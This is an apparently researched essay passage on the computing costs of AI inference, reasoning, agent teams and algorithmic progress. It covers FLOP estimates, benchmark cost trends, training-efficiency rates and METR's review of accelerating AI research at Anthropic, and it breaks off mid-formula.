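A model with 40 billion active parameters uses 2 × (40 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write a million tokens. An H100 at 40% utilisation can do this in about 200 seconds. Reading a token takes as much computation as writing one, unless the model has already processed it and kept it in its cache. As in training, the rule omits the computation used for attention.

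A single chain of a million tokens takes far longer than 200 seconds, because each token depends on the one before and memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate them. A dense model with 40 billion parameters at 8 bits can generate at most about 84 tokens per second on an H100, so the chain takes over three hours. A hundred separate chains of 10,000 tokens could finish in about two minutes if their caches fit in memory, because the chip can add a token to every chain each time it reads the parameters. Extra chips therefore help much more with many attempts than with one long chain of reasoning.

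### How far reasoning replaces size

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, scored higher when it used more computing per question, without further training. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's chart shows that about 100 times as much computing per question raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised the score only from 33% to 66%. These figures are rough because the chart has few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from its computing axis.

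Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on three of four measures, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The fourth measure, which gives a model no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Developers also increased reinforcement learning over the same months, so the trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning alone.

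Better models can later reach the same result with less reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive.

A test from October 2026 shows that extra reasoning can do little for a weaker model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. Each agent used its highest reasoning setting, had web access and could run programs on a small computer with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory.

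| Model | Solved | Tokens written | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.9 million | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 7.2 million | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 5.8 million | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 23.0 million | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 (at list prices) | 21 | 9.7 million | $312 | $14.84 |

DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra but solved little more than half as many problems, all of which Astra also solved. Web access didn't close the gap either, since DeepSeek's model solved 25 problems without it. The weaker models also made many mistakes that more tokens don't necessarily correct. Two of these models applied a published paper's formulas for five dimensions unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. With web access, Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem and gave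 no answer, although it solved the same problem without web access.

The agents ran only once on each problem, so Astra's small lead over Opus 5.5 could be chance, and the two tied at 46 without web access. Astra's lead over the other three models is too large to be chance. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. As recently as February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that models including o1 and o3-mini left most research-level problems unsolved.

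By the FLOP rule, DeepSeek's model needed about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for all 50 problems, or 40 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation. It also used the least computing per problem solved. It got 27 answers right, but a physicist using it would not know which ones.

### Repeated attempts with a checker

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

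1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of solving it at least once. If the chance is one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000, and if the model can never solve the problem, more attempts don't help. These figures are for independent attempts. Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so more are needed in practice.

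A larger model can take less computing overall if it succeeds more often. Suppose each attempt takes 50,000 tokens. A model with 40 billion active parameters and a 1% success rate needs 300 attempts, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A model ten times as large that succeeds half the time needs five attempts, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a sixth as much. However, the smaller model fits on a smaller machine.

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) compares the costs of systems that write such proofs. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 86.5% of one set of problems using ten days of computing on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem, worth about $168. AlephProver solved 94% at an average of $54. The paper's own newer system costs under $5 per problem on a flat-rate subscription, but it would cost about $29 at metered prices,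 which are a fairer guide to how much hardware it uses.

### Teams of agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a discovery that Claude agents made with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 sequences of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They used about 210 million tokens, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System That Could Rewrite The Future*. The search produced 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic narrowed to 20, and one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern that resembles the gene-editing system CRISPR.

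Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished doctoral research in Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. Anthropic says this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

The search used little computing for its number of agents. Each agent used under 3 tokens per second on average, perhaps because it spent much of its time waiting for tools. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but if it has 100 billion active parameters, all the agents' tokens together would take 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in 29 hours.

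OpenAI used far more computing that month on one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down: speeds in an initially smooth fluid can grow without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI told some groups of agents to prove that the equations can break down and others to prove that they can't. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Staff used software to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents also received a solution to a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours.

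With the same assumption of 100 billion active parameters for every model, the three cases compare as follows:

| Task | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one H100 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average physics problem, GPT-6 Astra | 77,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 39 seconds |
| DNA search | 210 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 hours |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 130 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 2 years |

The physics figure includes newly read tokens, which outnumbered written ones three to one. OpenAI's figure for the proof covers only written tokens, so the true total is higher. The model may well also have more than 100 billion active parameters.

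The cost of the proof gives a second, larger estimate of the hardware. Based on the token count, about 200 H100s could have done the arithmetic in 88 hours. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At $2 per H100-hour, the rate Hyperstack charged for its Kimi K3 cluster, $2 million would rent about 11,000 H100s for 88 hours.

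Part of the gap could be profit. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. If the executives had prices like these in mind, OpenAI used less hardware than their dollar figure suggests. Even 11,000 H100s would be under 1% of Colossus 2. A private researcher could not easily pay to run them for 88 hours, but that would provide only about 0.3% of the computation used to train Grok 4.

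Token counts also leave out the computing that an agent's tools use. When Claude models designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, Anthropic gave them up to 12,500 H100-hours over two days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The models used existing open-source programs to design and screen the proteins. That allowance is more than 400 times the computing estimated for the DNA search's tokens.

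### The price of a fixed score

A low price per token can hide a high price per answer if a model reasons at length. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens at the time. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted the formula

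log(cost) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × time.

The middle term accounts for differences in score, so c measures how fast the cost of a fixed score changes. For graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. It fell fastest for high scores, dropping 31-fold a year in the top band of science scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices for programming, too few to rule out the possibility of no progress.

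To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cheaper chips and competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which probably carry a small markup because any provider can sell them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. An estimate in FLOP should therefore use a rate of about threefold a year, and an estimate in dollars should use five- to tenfold.

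Over the same period, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. Record scores therefore often come from more expensive models, even though matching the previous year's record becomes much cheaper.

### Ord's worry about the cost of each task

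In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord warned in December 2025 that METR's record task lengths might be the result of increasing spending. He divided the cost of an agent's work by the time a person would need for the same task, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a human engineer's $120. Using a METR chart of several models, he found that their lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3.

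Hourly rates rose steeply as each model approached its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. Eventually 10% more spending lengthens the tasks a model can do by only 1%, which Ord takes as the start of the model's plateau. The models that managed the longest tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates. If that continues, agents will be able to do long tasks well before it makes economic sense to use them.

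Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covers few models, and METR may have used prices for OpenAI's reasoning models that were several times too high.

One reply, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so only a rise relative to human cost is a problem. Ord's hourly rate already corrects for this, so the objection applies better to comparisons of total cost. A comment in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* summarises a different argument, made by OpenAI, that the value of the work is growing exponentially along with its cost.

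Epoch AI raises the stronger objection that every model in Ord's analysis was state of the art when it came out, so the analysis can't show how quickly the cost of a given level of ability falls afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls five- to tenfold each year, which is similar to Gundlach and colleagues' figure. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI accepts that the fall may slow, because very small models may never make good general agents and heavily distilled models tend to be brittle.

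The physics results support Epoch AI's view, at least for self-contained calculations. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 for a problem that could take an expert a day, or about 30 cents per hour of the expert's time, assuming an eight-hour day. The Navier–Stokes proof fits Ord's account better, since it cost millions of dollars when it first became possible. If the price of such proofs also fell five- to tenfold a year, a $6.5 million proof would cost between $6,500 and $52,000 after three years, but nobody has measured the trend on problems that hard.

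## Correcting an estimate for better training methods

An estimate of training compute holds only for the methods of its own date. To carry it forward, a forecaster divides by the expected improvement:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now / r^t

Here r is the yearly compute-equivalent gain. If methods improve threefold a year (r = 3), a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when it first appeared needs 10²⁶/27, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three years later. If they improve sixteenfold a year (r = 16), it needs 10²⁶/4,096, or 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. A 90-day training run on H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 1,200 chips in the first case and a single eight-chip server in the second. Researchers have published rates below three and above sixteen, so the choice of rate usually matters more than any error in the starting figure.

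Using a single rate also means assuming that better methods help small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the gain as a function of compute. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some result and a new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's gain at that scale. A gain of 2 at every scale halves the compute needed for both a student's experiment and a frontier run. If the gain grows with C, an estimate from large runs overstates the gain for a small developer.

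### From image recognition to benchmark scores

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to train a network to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The compute that language models need for a given performance is usually estimated to fall threefold a year. This figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now gives the figure a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. But developers with more compute may also have had better methods, which would make it hard to tell which of the two improved the results. Parker Whitfill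 has argued that correcting for this might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead of loss. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number per model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

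where k is the benefit of more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within one family, which share the same methods. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

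Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. Using Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. A low k means that extra compute has little effect, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. They also tracked the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most capable ones, which gave ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

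Ho's best guess in 2026 is that training methods become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This estimate is higher partly because it includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Ho also gives a reason to doubt it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient.

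### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions using ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and measure how much compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. On a small transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, they varied the simple function applied after each sum, the way the model represents word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, the schedule for the size of each training step, and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than half.

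The gains also overlapped. Moving from an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers, to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain in the small models, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho's 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

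To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.089) for 2017-style transformers, where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Later improvements to transformers raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093.

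The other change that matters more at scale is the move from Kaplan's division of compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. The two give similar results at about 10²⁰ FLOP and then diverge. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold |
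| All other changes | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Because gains multiply, their shares of the total must be calculated from logarithms. The first two changes together give a 1,309-fold gain, which is 88% of the 3,360-fold total by this measure (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360). Over eleven years, the total gain averages 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year for a 22,000-fold gain.

This implies that much of the measured progress came from spending more compute on two old ideas. Someone training models with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only 20-fold in efficiency over the decade, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. If developers keep one mixture-of-experts design and only train it with more compute each year, its efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

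The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation from small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, the largest LSTM had 20.5 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures lie about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed at their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Although the experiments are therefore poor evidence for any particular total, they are decent evidence that scale matters, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range.

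The "other changes" may depend on scale too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one study and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew at its historical rate, but only every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

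Scale dependence can't explain all the gains in capability. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his review even though training compute didn't grow much, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

### Better data, and what counts as a method

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that most of the improvement credited to algorithms came from training data. Developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and then to text that other models wrote for the tasks the developers cared about.

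Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave only a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold gain expected if the two separate gains had multiplied.

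The models answered fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and other tests might favour different data. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without running out of capacity. Many improvements to model design don't show up at this scale because they mainly keep very large training runs stable. The experiment therefore probably understates the yearly gain at the frontier, and perhaps overstates how much of it comes from data.

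Distillation can produce much larger gains, but some of the gain comes from not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold for someone who already has the larger model, but anyone starting from nothing has to train both.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates five kinds of improvement that a single rate mixes together:

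| Kind of improvement | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | The transformer and Chinchilla's correction, then perhaps tenfold since 2018, about 30% a year |
| Longer texts | Important, but hard to put a number on |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Large at first, but with a ceiling |
| Data, including distillation | Important, of unknown size for training |
| New abilities, such as long reasoning and handling images | Not really a gain in efficiency |

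Byrnes wrote the post quickly and has no experience of training language models, so the numbers are rough, but the warning about double counting is sound. Suppose a company has 60% utilisation, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of slow connections, and then returns to 60% through better programming. Its engineers could fairly claim a 1.5-fold gain. But an outsider who had already assumed 60% utilisation on all the new chips would count that gain twice by including it as well. Byrnes suspects that something similar inflates a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the gain is about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years.

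As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy. For $73, it can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning and 8 for data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP needed, so by this estimate the compute-equivalent gain is 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Attributing the whole saving to better methods would give 2.5-fold a year.

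### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The starting point was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach considers such contests useful data because entrants fully document every record. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of METR's analysis.

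That is about 6.5-fold a year, four times the yearly rate that Patel and Han measured in small models. Part of the difference is that the contest measures time instead of FLOP. Entrants can win by keeping the chips busier, and Byrnes mentions a 9% improvement from installing a newer version of a software library. Such gains run out as utilisation approaches its ceiling. Entrants also tune everything to one model and one target, starting from a program that nobody had optimised for speed.

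The list of records is still good evidence that many small ideas can add up quickly, and at least one of them worked at scale. Contributors introduced Muon, a better algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, in the third record, and developers have since used it to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But METR warns that the list shows only the ideas that worked, and that training a model with 124 million parameters may have little in common with training one with 100 billion.

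### The cost of catching up

The highest estimates describe how fast other developers can reproduce an existing capability. This is easier than advancing the frontier, because these developers know the goal is possible and can train on the output of stronger models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, covers models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line to them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's judgement of which lines were most informative gives a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60. For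 example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40-fold a year.

A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. If their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, almost any later model would look like a breakthrough. The critic also pointed out that results in the main analysis ranged from about twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another.

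Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The median stayed at 16-fold, while the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong. Still, removing just two models changed the average considerably, so the median is the safer figure.

Scher and the critic also made similar predictions. Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall twentyfold within a year, and the critic expected about thirteenfold. They agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up. Both also accepted that the method is biased upward, since newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks without being better in general. Newer models also tend to reason at length, which lowers the training compute needed for a given score but raises the compute needed for each use.

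MIRI gives Scher's overall estimate for the following year as twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Choosing a rate

These are the main results as yearly factors, with ranges where the researchers give them:

| Source | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Public recipes and data, 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Mostly model design, extrapolated to 10²² FLOP |
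| Ho's 2024 study | 3 (1.5–64) | Pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10 (2–50) | All training |
| MIRI | 16–60 | Catching up with existing models |

The best rate to use depends on who is training the model. For a leading developer, tenfold a year is a reasonable central figure if the estimate includes reinforcement learning, and threefold if it covers pretraining alone. A follower who can learn from stronger models may manage ten- to twentyfold. Someone with a small, fixed amount of hardware and no stronger model to learn from should expect closer to twofold.

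The starting figure should come from an efficient model. Grok 4 took over five times as much compute as some leading Claude models of 2026, so a forecast that starts from it and applies efficient developers' rate of improvement will be too high for years. If the starting model was wasteful, some of the early fall in compute will be a one-off correction that the forecaster shouldn't project forward.

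An estimate should count each improvement only once. If it already allows for better utilisation, faster 8-bit chips or falling prices, its rate for training methods should cover only reductions in the FLOP needed. A forecaster who uses a catch-up rate should also say that it excludes the compute used to train the stronger models.

High rates of improvement in training efficiency are safe to use only for short forecasts. At sixtyfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 4.6 × 10²⁰ after three years, which one eight-chip H100 server could perform in under two days. But the trend lines behind that rate each cover less than two and a half years.

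Older rates may also be too low for 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. His *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency. If methods are improving twice as fast, the yearly factor is squared, so threefold becomes ninefold and tenfold becomes a hundredfold. Neither source directly measures the new rate of improvement in methods, which is a reason to raise the top of the range before moving its centre.

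Ho's interval implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will therefore take between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵ in a year, a 25-fold spread. After three years, the range is 8 × 10²⁰ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, a spread of more than 15,000-fold. Updating the starting figure every year to match the most efficient recent model therefore improves a forecast more than refining the rate does.

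## Judging how much computing the research itself needs

Better methods reduce the computing a training run needs, but researchers use computing to find them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas for improving a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It tests each idea in a run of 10²³ FLOP, the best 100 again at 10²⁴, and the best 10 at 10²⁵. Each round uses a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the experiments take three times as much computing as the final run, although no single experiment is more than a tenth of its size. Another developer who learns which ideas worked can skip all three rounds.

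Most of this computing goes to ideas that fail. Two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun also told METR that they had spent most of their hours on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The larger tests are still necessary, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Other ideas help only in large runs, so a first round of small tests would reject them. If the laboratory guards against this by trying 30 ideas instead of 10 at 10²⁵ FLOP, its experiments take five times as much computing as the final run.

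### How laboratories divide their computing

OpenAI's spending in 2024 was more lopsided than this example. Epoch AI estimates that it divided up as follows:

| Use of computing | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

For every dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent about nine on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the spending on final runs. Epoch AI assumes that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the geometric midpoints of those ranges give about $390 million.

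The totals come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the final quarter. They leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from papers, rumours and the leading models' output. Based on Denain and Wu's estimates, MiniMax spent only $3.40 on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final runs, but Z.ai spent about $7. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Excluding those models, final runs take about 12% of its research computing, the same share as at Z.ai.

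The absolute amounts are better evidence that following the leaders is cheaper. In a year, Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing and MiniMax spent $141 million. OpenAI's $5 billion was about 23 times the first amount and 35 times the second. Part of the saving came from building weaker models than OpenAI's. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for having a tenth of the computing. Even a company that could copy a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved further ahead.

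An estimate of the computing needed to reach a capability first should be several times the amount used in the final training run, and perhaps ten times. For a developer who copies a published method, the final run alone gives a closer estimate.

OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It has committed about $50 billion to all computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 total. If research again accounts for half, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on it, five times as much as in 2024.

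### What OpenAI's loss record shows

One measure of what this research has achieved is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which tracks how well its models predict the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 and 0.73 for a newer internal model. Almost all of the fall since GPT-4 is recent. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI describes a steep acceleration in 2026, whereas under a scaling law, progress would slow if computing grew at a steady rate.

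The scaling law also gives a rough idea of how much extra computing would have produced the same fall with unchanged methods. The answer depends on the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have, and OpenAI doesn't know where that is. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to ordinary text, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth the following:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss | Equivalent increase in computing |
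|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 19-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | about 70-fold |

The same fall could thus reflect a modest improvement or a very large one.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The record is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory could have made this progress with little computing.

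Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which could have hidden some progress after GPT-4. If each token covers 5% more text, an equally good model has a 5% higher loss per token, for example 0.90 instead of 0.86. The change can't explain the fall in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

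Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokens, so both Microsoft and OpenAI now have models with a loss well below GPT-4's. This is only a partial check on OpenAI's result, because a fault in the test set would affect both companies.

### Anthropic's faster progress

METR spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

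METR was confident that this did not come from "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates that computing is currently tripling each year.

If computing contributed as much each year as before, everything else must have improved at more than 1.9 times its old rate. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year, 5 from more computing and 5 from better methods and data. If scores now rise by 19 points a year and computing still contributes 5, methods and data contribute 14, almost three times as much as before.

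METR estimated that AI use in research caused about 80% of the speed-up, but considered that figure very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing that evidence could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

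METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, including a shortage of computing for experiments, and found no significant obstacle. Mowshowitz reports that METR's view changed several times as it received more data, and that it is not confident in the result. The finding concerns a company whose computing is still growing, so it does not show what would happen if the computing stayed fixed.

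### Could a shortage of experiments hold back automated research?

Suppose AI gives a laboratory 100 times as much research labour, but the laboratory gets no more chips for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that the pace of research follows roughly

pace = L^0.55 × E^0.45,

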